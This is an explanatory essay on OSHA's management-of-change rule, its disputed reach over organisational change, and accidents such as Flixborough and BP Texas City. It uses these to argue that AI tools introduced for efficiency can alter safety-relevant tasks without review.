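# How AI tools escape safety review when they are introduced as efficiency upgrades

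## Management of change: what the OSHA rule requires

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure for reviewing the safety of a change and authorising it before anyone makes it. Much of the US chemical industry has been legally required to follow one since 1992, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety management (PSM) standard, 29 CFR 1910.119. OSHA, the federal regulator of workplace safety, wrote the standard in response to catastrophic accidents at chemical plants around the world. The MOC requirements are in paragraph (l) and take up less than a page.

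The management-of-change paragraph is relevant outside the chemical industry because the problem it addresses can arise wherever an organisation buys an AI tool to save time. A plant might buy a tool that drafts maintenance schedules to save its planners a few hours a week. If the drafts also leave longer gaps between inspections of a pipe that carries flammable gas, the tool has changed a task on which people's safety depends, although nobody bought it for that purpose and the change probably does not appear in the purchase order. If the plant holds enough dangerous chemicals to be covered by the PSM standard, the employer must check the effect on safety, in writing, before making the change. The standard places no such duty on most offices, hospitals and AI companies, so applying the plant's example to them is an argument by analogy.

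### Terms, and which processes the rule covers

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a tank of chlorine. A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits the harm, such as a relief valve, an alarm, or an operator who makes inspection rounds. Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm and for the safeguards against each.

OSHA's standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires a hazard analysis of every process it covers. It allows several methods, from a checklist to fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A team must do the analysis, and at least one member must be an employee with experience of that process. The team must consider what happens when a safeguard fails, as well as human factors, meaning how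 well the equipment and procedures suit the people who use them. A team must update the analysis at least every five years.

Whether the standard covers a process depends mostly on the quantity of chemicals it holds. Each listed chemical has a threshold. For flammable gases, and for liquids that give off ignitable vapour below 100 °F, the general threshold is 10,000 pounds in one location, with exceptions for fuel that the workplace burns itself and for liquids in unpressurised storage tanks. OSHA's current enforcement directive, which *AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (Keith, 2024) adopted for the state of Alaska, explains how to apply these thresholds. Under the directive, coverage depends on whether the process holds the threshold quantity at any single moment, regardless of how likely a release is.

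In one of the directive's examples, two pressurised propane tanks hold 8,000 pounds each and share a containment wall. A fire at one could spread to the other, so OSHA treats them as one covered process containing 16,000 pounds. Two ammonia tanks of the same size in the same layout are not covered, because a spill from one would not make the other leak. Their operator therefore has no MOC duty under this standard when it alters them.

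"Lab" can mean a scientific laboratory or a company that trains AI models. The PSM standard does not exempt scientific laboratories. One with a threshold quantity of a listed chemical has a covered process. But the directive also describes a small research laboratory with a pilot plant that the standard does not cover, because it holds too little of any listed chemical and keeps its flammable liquids in unpressurised tanks. An AI company without such chemicals has no covered process, whatever its models can do. The developer of an AI system builds it, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. An AI company can be both. Internal deployment is an AI company's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the public can use the same model.

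The rule can cover software. The directive counts the software of a plant's distributed control system, the network of computers that runs its valves and pumps, among the parts of a process whose failure could lead to a catastrophic release. Employers must evaluate changes to such parts, so the rule would apply by default to an AI tool that adjusts a covered process through its control system. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a tool that only writes a schedule for a human planner, because that depends on how the rule defines a change.

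### Paragraph (l), step by step

A trigger is a defined event or condition that makes a review compulsory. In paragraph (l)(1), the trigger is a change to process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, or a change to facilities that affects a covered process. The employer must have written procedures for managing these changes and must follow them. The only exception is for replacements in kind, discussed below.

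"Procedures" is the word that takes the rule beyond hardware. Suppose a plant inspects a run of pipe every three years and wants to move to every five. Nobody will cut or weld anything, but the inspection interval belongs to the plant's written maintenance procedures, so the trigger applies. Before the change takes effect, paragraph (l)(2) obliges the employer to address five matters:

1. The technical basis for the change. Here that would be the evidence that five years is soon enough, for instance past measurements of how fast the pipe corrodes.
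2. Its impact on safety and health. If the wall loses 0.2 millimetres a year, it can now lose 1.0 millimetre between inspections where it used to lose 0.6. Is there enough metal for that, and who would be standing nearby if there were not?
3. Modifications to operating procedures, such as new instructions for the operators who walk past the pipe on their rounds.
4. The time period. The longer interval might be permanent, or it might last only until the next planned shutdown.
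5. Authorisation: who has to approve the change.

The rule specifies which questions an employer must address but not how thoroughly. It does not prescribe a method, a minimum team or the seniority of the person who signs. Nor does every change require a new hazard analysis. OSHA states in the directive that an employer need not carry one out for a modified facility, but must still evaluate the effect on safety and health under paragraph (l)(2). An MOC review can therefore be much lighter than the analysis behind the original design. This makes it practical for a plant that makes frequent changes, but it also means that a completed form is weak evidence of careful thought.

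Under paragraph (l)(3), the employer must inform operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose tasks will change, and train them in the change before the process, or the affected part of it, starts up. If the change makes the plant's process safety information out of date, such as its piping diagrams or its safe limits for temperature and pressure, the employer must update that information under (l)(4). Paragraph (l)(5) requires the same for operating procedures. The next hazard analysis and the next MOC review both start from these documents, so a team with outdated ones would be analysing the plant as it was before the change.

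When a modification is significant enough to alter the process safety information, the employer must also carry out a pre-startup safety review, which confirms, among other things, that the modification has met the MOC requirements. A change to procedures alone may not be reviewed again until the next five-yearly update of the hazard analysis. The directive lets employers discard the MOC record of a procedural change once that update includes it.

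### Replacement in kind

Plants constantly replace worn parts, and fully reviewing every new bolt would take time away from the reviews that matter. The standard therefore exempts a replacement in kind, which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification".

A relief valve on a pressure vessel opens automatically when the pressure gets too high. Its specification gives its opening pressure, the flow it must handle and the materials that can withstand the vessel's contents. If the plant replaces a worn-out valve with one that meets the whole specification, that is a replacement in kind and needs no MOC review. Installing a valve that opens at a higher pressure is a change, even if it fits in the same place and looks the same. The same test applies to small components. In the directive, OSHA gives the example of a gasket, the seal between two joined surfaces. A new gasket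 that meets the original specification is a replacement in kind, while one of a different material, composition, shape, size or design requires an MOC review.

The test is good because it compares a part with a written document, regardless of how routine the job feels. One of its two weaknesses is that if the specification omits a property that turns out to matter, a part that differs in that property still passes.

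Screening is the first, usually quick decision about whether a job is a replacement in kind or a change that needs a full review. OSHA does not require employers to keep management of change (MOC) paperwork to prove that a replacement was in kind. Employers must keep their equipment information accurate, so an inspector can still compare an installed part with its specification. But the screening decision may go unrecorded, and a wrong one may be discovered only if someone happens to check the part.

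### What OSHA cited refineries for

The best published evidence of how far the trigger reaches comes from oil refineries. In June 2007 OSHA began a special inspection programme for them, because no other industry had had as many fatal or catastrophic releases since the standard came in. The inspections ran for four years. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) describes the parts of the standard for which inspectors issued the most citations, and MOC is one of five. These are examples of changes that refineries made without using MOC:

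| Kind of change | What the refineries did |
|---|---|
| Equipment design | Changed an alarm set point; installed a bypass around a control valve; changed materials of construction |
| Operating procedures | Changed how workers add methanol by hand to an injection tank; changed the procedure for installing a new type of relief device |
| Inspection and maintenance | Changed the interval between inspections of piping; changed the number of points at which inspectors measure a pipe's thickness |
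| Facilities | Put up a light wood or metal shed near a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products; altered a control room inside a process unit |
| Temporary changes | Used temporary supports while installing a vessel or piping; used a shed or break area as a control room during work on the real one |

Several of these involve no new equipment. An alarm set point, for example, is a number in a control system. Suppose a tank fills by one per cent of its height each minute and the high-level alarm sounds at 80 per cent. The operators then have twenty minutes before the tank overflows. If someone moves the alarm to 90 per cent because it keeps going off, they have ten. The review is supposed to determine whether the new setting is an improvement. It may be, since OSHA also faulted refineries whose operators had to keep track of an unrealistic number of alarms at once.

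Inspection intervals and measurement points come closest to the scheduling tool described earlier. Longer intervals and fewer measurements save money immediately, while any harm may take years to appear, as a pipe that has thinned without anyone checking it. OSHA's reading predates the refinery programme. The directive traces it to a 1996 interpretation letter, which applied MOC to changes in maintenance procedures and in the frequency of inspection, testing and preventive maintenance. On that reading, the planner's AI tool triggers a review if its output changes the interval for covered equipment, but buying the tool does not obviously trigger one. A plant that screens purchases but not schedules could therefore miss the change.

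Some employers had MOC procedures that set no time limit for temporary changes, and others set a limit but exceeded it. OSHA relays advice from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, that the procedure should include a step to confirm that the plant has removed the temporary arrangement by the agreed date. The time period, one of the five matters in paragraph (l)(2), is important because temporary changes can fail dangerously, as a temporary bypass pipe did at Flixborough, England, in 1974.

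The list shows which kinds of change OSHA regards as subject to review and that refineries failed to review some of them. It gives no rates, so readers cannot use it to work out what share of alarm changes, for example, goes unreviewed. Its value as evidence is also limited because it comes from an industry that OSHA had singled out for its bad record.

### The dispute over organisational change

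The five categories (chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities) do not explicitly include people. A company that merges with another, lets experienced operators go or cuts its maintenance budget does not appear to have changed any of the five. Whether such decisions need an MOC review has been in dispute since 2007. The dispute is relevant to AI tools because an employer may introduce one so that fewer people can do the same work.

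The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot write rules. After the explosions that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, it concluded that badly managed mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts had greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe there. In March 2007 it recommended that OSHA amend the PSM standard to require an MOC review of organisational changes that may affect process safety. It named mergers and reorganisations, changes in staffing levels or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) cites a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical processing companies assessed organisational change in their MOC programmes. The answers were self-reported and predate public debate on the issue, but they suggest that more than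 half of the companies either did not think the existing rule covered such changes or did not act on it.

OSHA replied that no amendment was necessary because the standard already covered these cases. It set out this position in a memorandum to its regional administrators of 31 March 2009. Fairfax (2009), in *Management of Organizational Change*, reasons through effects. An organisational change as such is not a trigger, but it becomes one when it leads, or could reasonably be expected to lead, to a change in one of the five listed categories. Fairfax, who directed OSHA's enforcement programmes, gives two examples:

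- An employer reduces the number of people who operate a process. The remaining operators may be unable to carry out the existing procedures, especially in an emergency, so the employer must manage the reduction through MOC and perhaps rewrite the procedures for the smaller crew.
- An employer makes a significant cut in the maintenance budget. If the department then has to test or repair equipment less often, its maintenance procedures have changed, and that change needs MOC.

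The management-of-change requirement does not cover changes among corporate or administrative staff whose duties are unrelated to operations or maintenance. Fairfax also tells inspectors to consider a citation where an employer reviewed an identified hazard but did not take the necessary safety measures in time, which implies that a review alone does not satisfy the duty.

In July 2013 the Board marked OSHA's reply "Open – Unacceptable Response" for two reasons. It considered a memorandum much less permanent than an amended rule. It also thought an employer might successfully contest a citation by arguing that the standard's wording gave no fair warning and that OSHA had in effect made a new rule without the required public procedure. Fairfax's memorandum lends some support to the second concern, because it states that it does not add to the types of change subject to MOC. An inspector who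 cites a staffing cut must still show which of the five categories the cut altered.

OSHA and the Board largely agree on which changes deserve a review, but they differ over what the employer has to ask first. Under OSHA's reading, a manager planning to cut a shift from six operators to four must notice that the cut will alter a procedure, and a manager who sees only a payroll matter will not notice. Under the Board's wording, the staffing change would itself be on the list, so the manager would have to ask whether it might affect process safety, which still takes judgement. The Board's position seems stronger on this point because OSHA's reading, though coherent, relies on foresight from the people least likely to be thinking about operating procedures.

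OSHA last amended the rule in February 2013, and its text still does not mention staffing or budgets. OSHA's current directive repeats the memorandum's examples, but a directive is guidance to inspectors and, like the memorandum, cannot add to employers' obligations. In March 2025, CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* counted 25 of the agency's 26 Texas City recommendations as successfully closed. ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary* noted that the remaining one is the recommendation to amend this rule.

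An amendment is not close, either. OSHA has a wider revision of the PSM standard pending, but the September 2025 regulatory agenda moved it to the category of long-term actions, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The government issued its 2026 agenda on 3 July, as Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* reported, and the revision is still in that category. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* explains that OSHA expects no new regulatory action on such items within twelve months. The Environmental Protection Agency is moving to loosen its parallel accident-prevention rule for chemical facilities. A proposal signed in February would bring that rule back into line with OSHA's and remove burdens the agency considers unnecessary (EPA, 2026). Congress kept the Chemical Safety Board funded for 2026 despite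 a White House proposal to abolish it, as King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* describes, so the Board can keep asking for an amendment.

### Three ways a change escapes review

A change can escape review because it is out of scope, because someone misclassified it, or because the organisation skipped the review. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

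A change is out of scope when no rule covers it. The operator of the two ammonia tanks and the small research laboratory are both in this position, so neither has broken the PSM standard by changing something without MOC. Training screeners better would not alter their legal position. Such changes would come under review only if a wider rule covered them or the organisation committed itself to reviewing them.

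A change is misclassified when the rule covers it but someone describes it so that the rule seems not to apply. For example, a gasket made of a new material is logged as a replacement in kind, or a cut in inspections appears only as a line in a budget. This can happen without any dishonesty. A common form, and the one most relevant to AI tools, is efficiency framing, which means describing a change by the time or money it saves without saying which safety-relevant task it alters. The description "Scheduling software, saves the planners six hours a week" may be true, but a screener can't tell from it that the inspection intervals are about to change. The remedy is to change the questions on the request form and who reads the answers.

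An organisation skips a review when the rule plainly applies but people ignore it, perhaps because they are in a hurry or have learned that ignoring it has no consequences. Even a perfect form would not prevent this, so the remaining remedies are supervision and enforcement.

Real cases are not always easy to classify. OSHA's refinery list does not show whether the people who put up a shed beside the hydrocracker knew they needed an MOC review and skipped it, or misclassified the change because they did not realise that a shed could be a change to the process. Organisational changes are even harder to classify. If OSHA's reading of its own rule is right, an employer who, without a review, cuts a crew so far that it can no longer follow the operating procedures has either misclassified the cut or skipped the review. If a court took the view that the Board fears, the same cut would have been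 out of scope.

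## Accidents that followed unreviewed changes

Four accidents show what can happen when a change is not reviewed: Flixborough in England in 1974, two American accidents in the autumn of 1998, and BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. No rule required a review at Flixborough, and the disaster is part of the reason such rules exist. The three American accidents happened after OSHA's standard took effect in 1992.

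### Flixborough, 1974

The Nypro works near the village of Flixborough made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one stage, air bubbled through cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a row of six large reactors. The cyclohexane was at 155 °C, about 75 degrees above its normal boiling point, and stayed liquid only because it was under about 8.6 bar of pressure. If a large hole opened, much of it would turn to vapour at once.

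On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff at the Flixborough chemical plant found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor. The next morning the plant manager saw a crack about six feet long in its shell. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the court of inquiry, describes how managers met that morning and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth reactor to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart the plant. Nobody at the meeting seems to have thought the connection was more than "a routine plumbing job". Workers finished the pipe by the evening of 29 March, and the plant was running again early on 1 April.

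The openings on the reactors were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on the site measured 20 inches. Each reactor also stood 14 inches lower than the one before it, so the pipe needed two bends. Each end connected to a bellows, a flexible corrugated section that lets pipework expand as it heats up. The engineers checked that the pipe was wide enough for the flow and that a straight pipe of that kind could hold the pressure. They made no calculations for the bent pipe or the bellows, and their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor.

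The missing calculation is short. Pressure P acting on a bellows of cross-section A produces a thrust of PA, which at Flixborough was about 38 tonnes at each end of the bypass. One end was lower than the other, so the two thrusts acted along parallel lines a distance 2e apart and produced a turning moment of PA × 2e on the pipe. Only sideways forces F at the two bellows, whose centres were 2L apart, could resist this moment. Balancing the moments gives F × 2L = PA × 2e, so F = PA × e/L, which was about 2.8 tonnes. In normal service a bellows should bear no sideways force.

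A reviewer could have seen from the manufacturer's guide to the bellows that the bypass needed better support. The guide stated clearly, with diagrams, that two bellows must not be out of line in the same pipe unless the pipe has adequate support. The bypass rested on scaffold poles that workers had put up to hold it during assembly. One engineer had sketched proper supports, but nobody installed them. The reviewer would not have needed to know the pressure at which the assembly would become unstable, which engineers in 1974 could not have calculated reliably and the court had to commission experiments to find.

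The bypass also undermined the plant's safety valves, although nobody had changed them. The valves opened at about 11 bar. According to Turney, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a retrospective in *The Chemical Engineer*, later calculations put the likely failure of the bellows at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, so the pipe could break before the valves opened. At least one technician habitually let the pressure drift a little above its target during start-up and then vented the excess. This was harmless on the original plant because the valves would have dealt with any serious excess. With the bypass in place, the same habit used up part of a much smaller margin, and the technicians had no way of knowing it. A hazard analysis that compared the strength of the new pipe with the setting of the valves would have exposed the problem. The court thought a strength test to the British Standard would almost certainly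 have broken the assembly and averted the disaster, but the plant tested only for leaks, at about 9 bar.

The pipe held for two months. It failed during a restart on Saturday 1 June, and at 4.53 pm the escaping cloud exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 others. Many more people would have been at work on a weekday.

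The crack that started all this came from an earlier change. Workers had sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute a small leak of cyclohexane, presumably as a precaution. The water contained nitrates, which can crack steel under stress, and the managers did not know this. It is less certain that a review would have helped here. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an article on management of change in the same anniversary series, thinks reviewers might have missed the danger. Spotting it might have taken both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes.

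The plant's staff had changed as well as its equipment. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, left in early 1974, and the company asked a colleague with an electrical qualification to coordinate the department. A senior engineer at one of the plant's owners had agreed to help if asked, but nobody asked. Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, argues that a management of change (MOC) system combined with sound design rules would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. He adds that even today a resignation would not necessarily trigger an MOC review, because it is not a change the organisation chooses.

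### The dispute over the cause

Engineers still disagree about why the bypass failed when it did. The Department of Employment inquiry concluded that the pressure and temperature during the restart were enough to cause the failure. They were higher than the bypass had been exposed to before, but not improper. The inquiry rejected a rival theory that a nearby 8-inch pipe burst first and a fire there brought down the bypass, because it required too many unlikely events in a row.

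John Cox, who had argued at the inquiry that the 8-inch pipe failed first, made the case again in 2007. The Society of Operations Engineers' *Flixborough revisited* describes his main objection to the court's explanation, which was that in the court's own simulation the bypass would have needed another 3.5 psi, about a quarter of a bar, to break. Jim Venart, a mechanical engineer, blamed the bypass but thought that vibration had first torn one of its bellows. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have caused the rupture.

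Another theory is that water in the reactors mixed suddenly with hot cyclohexane, boiled and drove up the pressure. Turney reports that in experiments for the regulator in 2000, the pressure rose by almost 4 bar. This would explain why a pipe that had held for two months failed during a restart. It would also mean that another unreviewed change contributed to the accident. Late in 1973, during a miners' overtime ban, the plant had switched off the reactors' stirrers to save electricity, and it left them off because production did not suffer. Without stirring, water could more easily have collected in a separate layer. If the theory is right, the plant judged the change by its effect on power use and output, and overlooked its effect on the water. But nobody has shown that this happened on 1 June, and Turney thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will now improve on the inquiry's conclusions.

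None of these theories excuses the bypass. Cox accepted that its poor support contributed seriously to the explosion, and Ralph King, who proposed the water theory, thought a well-built plant would probably have survived the surge. The theories differ on how much of the disaster to attribute to the bypass, but the case for reviewing it is nearly as strong under any of them.

### Equilon Anacortes, 1998

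A refinery's delayed coker turns heavy, tar-like oil into lighter fuels and leaves petroleum coke, a coal-like solid, in drums several storeys high. When a drum is full, operators normally inject steam and then water to cool the contents before they open it. On 24 November 1998 a storm cut the power at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, when one drum was about 7 per cent full. It took twelve hours to restore the steam supply. By then the oil in the drum's inlet pipe had begun to set, and operators could not inject steam by the usual route.

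The CSB's *Management of Change*, a safety bulletin of August 2001, traces the staff's next step to an incident two years earlier. In 1996 operators had cooled another partly filled drum with water, and when they opened it, water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended written procedures for such drums, but nobody finished them. The supervisor in 1998 remembered the incident and ordered the night shift to let the drum stand and cool without adding any water.

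The next morning the supervisor met the operators, with no engineer present, to decide how to empty the drum. The exposed part of its bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside showed about 230 °F, where a full drum would typically show 800 °F. The group concluded that the contents were not very hot and that they could safely open the drum after injecting some steam. They kept the number of people small, and the workers who removed the bolts wore breathing apparatus in case of toxic fumes. When an operator lowered the bottom cover, hot vapour burst out and caught fire, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contractors.

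Only the material next to the walls had cooled. It insulated the core, where the remaining heat was still breaking down the oil and producing hot vapour under pressure. The time heat takes to escape through a solid mass grows roughly with the square of its thickness, so the middle can stay hot long after the surface has cooled. About 37 hours had passed since the power failed, but according to CSB, a heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool.

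No one had altered the equipment, and nobody seems to have thought of the plan as a change. There was also no written procedure for a partly filled drum, so a screener who looked only for departures from written instructions might have found none. The Board therefore recommended that MOC policies also cover abnormal situations. It added that staff need defined limits for temperature, pressure and similar variables to recognise when a situation is abnormal enough to need a review.

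### CONDEA Vista, 1998

Six weeks before the Equilon fire, a reactor exploded at CONDEA Vista's plant in Baltimore, which made an ingredient of biodegradable detergents. The process needed aluminium chloride as a catalyst. The plant had added it as a powder until that summer, when it began adding powdered aluminium instead, which reacted with hydrogen chloride inside the reactor to form aluminium chloride.

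The catalyst was the same, but the powder was denser, and at first the plant added too much of it. The reactor's stirrer could not keep the powder moving, so aluminium sank, collected as sludge and blocked the bottom outlet. According to the CSB, investigators worked this out afterwards. Anyone reviewing the switch beforehand would at least have had reason to ask whether the stirrer could handle a denser powder.

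Staff then tried to clear the blockage, first with high-pressure nitrogen and then with oil. When both failed, they asked a plant chemist what would dissolve the sludge. The chemist found that water did not react with fresh aluminium powder but did react with the sludge, giving off heat and a white gas. The chemist still judged water suitable. An engineer estimated how much heat the reaction could release, and the two proposed adding eight parts of water to one of solids as fast as possible, so that the extra water would absorb the heat. After the water went in, the temperature reading rose by 5 to 10 °C and levelled off, and the chemist and the engineer went home.

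That evening the shift supervisor telephoned the process supervisor and suggested that a short burst of steam might help, and the process supervisor agreed. The supervisor left the night shift a one-line instruction to use steam, which the night supervisor took to mean continuous steam. Within minutes the steam reacted with the aluminium and aluminium chloride in the sludge, and the reactor exploded. The explosion injured four people and caused about $13 million in damage.

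At Baltimore, unlike at Anacortes, technically trained people had done an experiment and a calculation, but they had no one to challenge their plan. Gas could escape freely in the laboratory, whereas the reactor was largely closed and held far more material. The temperature sensor sat in a stagnant pipe and did not show how hot the reactor was. The plan depended on adding water quickly and without interruption, and steam was never part of it. The CSB thought that a hazard analysis could have helped identify the dangers, and that a technical manager who had to approve the procedure might have noticed its flaws.

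### BP Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for high-octane petrol. They pumped liquid into a distillation tower for three hours without letting any out. A faulty instrument showed the level at about 8 feet and falling when it was 158 feet. The tower overflowed into the pressure-relief system, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack open to the air. An idling vehicle probably ignited the vapour. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers that the refinery had placed close by.

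Why did nobody notice that the tower was filling up? One person at the control board was running three process units. By BP's own estimate, routine work on them took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and the start-up came on top of that. The flow into the unit and the flow out appeared on different screens. The operator had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) links this situation to changes over the previous six years, and the refinery had treated those changes in very different ways:

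| Change | Review | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: one board operator for two units, where there had been two | An MOC review recommended an extra board operator for critical steps in start-ups and shutdowns | The start-up procedure required a second operator only for certain activities |
| 2001: a third unit for the same operator | An MOC review called for two board operators at planned start-ups, and for a simulator or regular drills | Management did not apply the staffing requirement to this part of the unit; the records wrongly showed a drill programme in place |
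| From 1999: merger with Amoco, whose central process safety group BP disbanded | Informal discussion | Process safety staff no longer reported to the refinery's senior executives |
| 1998 to 2004: training budget halved | No formal review | The training department shrank from 28 people to 8 |
| Late 2004: a double-wide trailer near the unit | A team began an MOC review, but no member knew how to do the required siting analysis | Contractors moved in before anyone had approved the trailer |
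| Early 2005: nine more trailers | None, although refinery policy required one | The number of people near the unit grew without any assessment |

Texas City is only partly a case of unreviewed change. Reviewers had twice found that the board operator needed more help, but management had not provided it by the day of the accident. The nine trailers are a clear example of skipped reviews. The refinery's policy also covered changes in staffing and organisation, but managers did not formally review the merger or the budget cuts. The Board believed that OSHA's rule did not require such reviews, so it wanted the rule amended.

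Even complete reviews might have missed something. The refinery had carried out hazard analyses of this unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003, and none identified the danger of overfilling the tower. CSB also compared the siting method that the trailer team could not use with the actual damage, and found that the method underestimated how badly an explosion would damage a trailer. CSB concluded only that the disaster would have been "less likely to occur" if BP had reviewed the safety effects of its changes to personnel, policy and organisation.

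### Why accident counts do not measure the risk

An accurate count of how often a missing or poor MOC review contributed to investigated accidents would be useful, but a manager could not judge from that alone how dangerous it is to make a change without review. The manager would also need to know how many unreviewed changes did no harm, and nobody investigates those.

Suppose that investigators study ten accidents and find an unreviewed change behind five of them. The share is one half. The table shows two invented groups of plants that would both produce it:

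| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed changes | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Accidents after unreviewed changes | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewed changes | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Accidents after reviewed changes | 5 | 5 |
| Risk per unreviewed change | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk per reviewed change | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,000 |

In Group A, unreviewed changes are nine times as likely as reviewed ones to end in an accident, while in Group B both kinds are equally likely to.

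Even a complete count could be misleading. If plants send their most dangerous-looking changes for review, the unreviewed ones will be mostly trivial, and a simple comparison will make skipping review look safer than it is. Hindsight has the opposite effect, because almost any plant will have changed something in the months before an accident, and an investigator who looks for a missing review is likely to find one.

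The accidents that get a full investigation are also few and severe. CSB's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) records 22 final reports over three years. They cover 24 incidents that caused 28 deaths, 115 serious injuries and more than $3 billion in damage. If Nypro had replaced the bypass pipe with a sound reactor in May 1974, the pipe would have served for several weeks without trouble, and no one would have investigated it.

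The four accidents are better evidence about causes than about frequency. At Flixborough nobody read the manufacturer's guide, and at Anacortes nobody worked out how fast a thick mass of tar cools. Either check would have taken hours or days, so it is credible that a review would have changed the outcome, but these cases don't show how many reviews a plant would have to carry out to prevent one such accident.

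### Savings, output and other motives

The people involved in these accidents had quite different aims. At Flixborough the aim was to resume production. The court cleared everyone of knowingly taking a risk with safety, and found no evidence that the company placed production before safety. But it had no doubt that the wish to restart led the managers to overlook the danger of running the other reactors without inspecting them, and it thought the same wish largely explained why they did not see the bypass as an engineering problem. This was pressure for output rather than efficiency framing, because they thought the bypass was easy and nobody had to describe it by the money it would save.

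The CSB reports no cost-saving motive for either of the 1998 accidents. At both plants, staff were trying to clear a vessel that they could not empty in the usual way. The Board noted that neither situation was an emergency and that there was time to investigate more thoroughly. An organisation with no interest in cutting costs could have made the same mistakes.

Texas City has the best-documented savings of these cases. In 1994 a consultants' study for Amoco, then the refinery's owner, estimated that cutting staff by 18 per cent at Texas City and a refinery in Indiana would save between $22 million and $33 million. The smaller crews would have no spare people for peaks in the workload. In 1999 BP cut Texas City's fixed costs by nearly a quarter. Merritt (2007), who chaired the Board, told Congress that BP had removed one of the two board operators that year "to economize". The trailers do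 not fit this pattern, because the refinery chose their location mainly for contractors' convenience.

BP disputed that its budget contributed to the explosion. Its spokesman pointed out that the company's own investigation had not identified funding decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a root cause. A broken level instrument is a more direct cause than a budget decision made in 1999, and a staff cut does not by itself overfill a tower. But the Board had documents that connected the cuts to training, staffing and maintenance, and a thinly staffed control room probably mattered on a day when one person had to follow three units.

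These accidents are therefore much stronger evidence that unreviewed change is dangerous than that efficiency framing helps changes escape review. Texas City is the only clear case of managers judging safety-relevant changes by their cost, and too much else was wrong there to isolate the effect. The refinery's training is probably the closest match to an AI tool bought to save time. With fewer trainers, the refinery moved much of its teaching from classrooms to computers, which the head of the training department called "a business decision to minimize costs". That description was accurate, but it left out that the computer lessons mostly taught facts, such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment, and gave operators little practice in diagnosing a unit that was behaving strangely.

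## How a safety-relevant change gets classed as routine

Most proposed changes get no review beyond an initial screening. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the nuclear industry's nearest equivalent to management of change (MOC), staff at an American nuclear reactor screen about 475 proposed changes a year and fully evaluate about five. These figures come from *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), an inquiry by the Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

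### Who fills in the form, and who can object

The person who fills in a screening form usually works for the department that wants the change. This makes sense because that person knows the job best, but the department also benefits if the change is classed as routine. Otherwise, a change at a nuclear plant can require a licence amendment, which involves an application, a technical review by NRC staff and a public notice that lets outsiders request a hearing. That process delays the project, but other people may be harmed if the change is wrongly classed as routine.

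A typical screening form has a description of the change, followed by yes-or-no questions about how it affects functions described in the plant's safety documents. If the description leaves something out, a screener can answer every question honestly and still miss it.

A "routine" classification is also hard to contest, because it leaves little for anyone else to read. Under industry guidance that the NRC accepts, the federal record-keeping duty applies only to full evaluations. For changes they screen out, plants keep whatever records their own procedures require. NRC inspectors sample the results every three years, and under the procedure in force in 2009 they looked at 12 to 25 screened-out changes per visit. At the average rate, a site with two reactors would carry out about 2,850 screenings in three years, so the inspectors would see less than 1 per cent of them. Screened-out changes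 also involve no amendment, so there is no public notice or hearing.

### Four labels

Describing a change as like-for-like, minor, temporary or administrative often makes it look routine. Any of these descriptions can be true of a change that disables a safeguard.

"Like-for-like" means the new item resembles the old one. OSHA's "replacement in kind" is a strict version, tied to the written specification. In looser use, people compare whatever they notice, such as the item's size and function. Suppose a plant replaces an old pressure display with a digital one. When the old display fails, it goes blank, but when the new one fails, it freezes and keeps showing the last reading. The two do the same job while they work, but operators who rely on a blank screen to warn them of a failure will get no warning from the new one.

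A change is called "minor" when it takes little work or alters little equipment, but neither is a good guide to its effect, as the alarm set point example showed. Small effects also accumulate. If ten successive changes each raise the chance of an accident by 5 per cent, together they raise it by about 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A screener who compares each change only with the plant as it stood the day before will see only a 5 per cent increase each time.

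An end date limits how long people are exposed to a temporary arrangement, but does not make the arrangement any stronger. The bypass pipe at Flixborough failed after two months. If a permanent pipe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year and a makeshift one had a 1 in 10 chance, a month with the makeshift pipe would carry a risk of about 1 in 120. That is about eight times the risk of a whole year with the permanent pipe.

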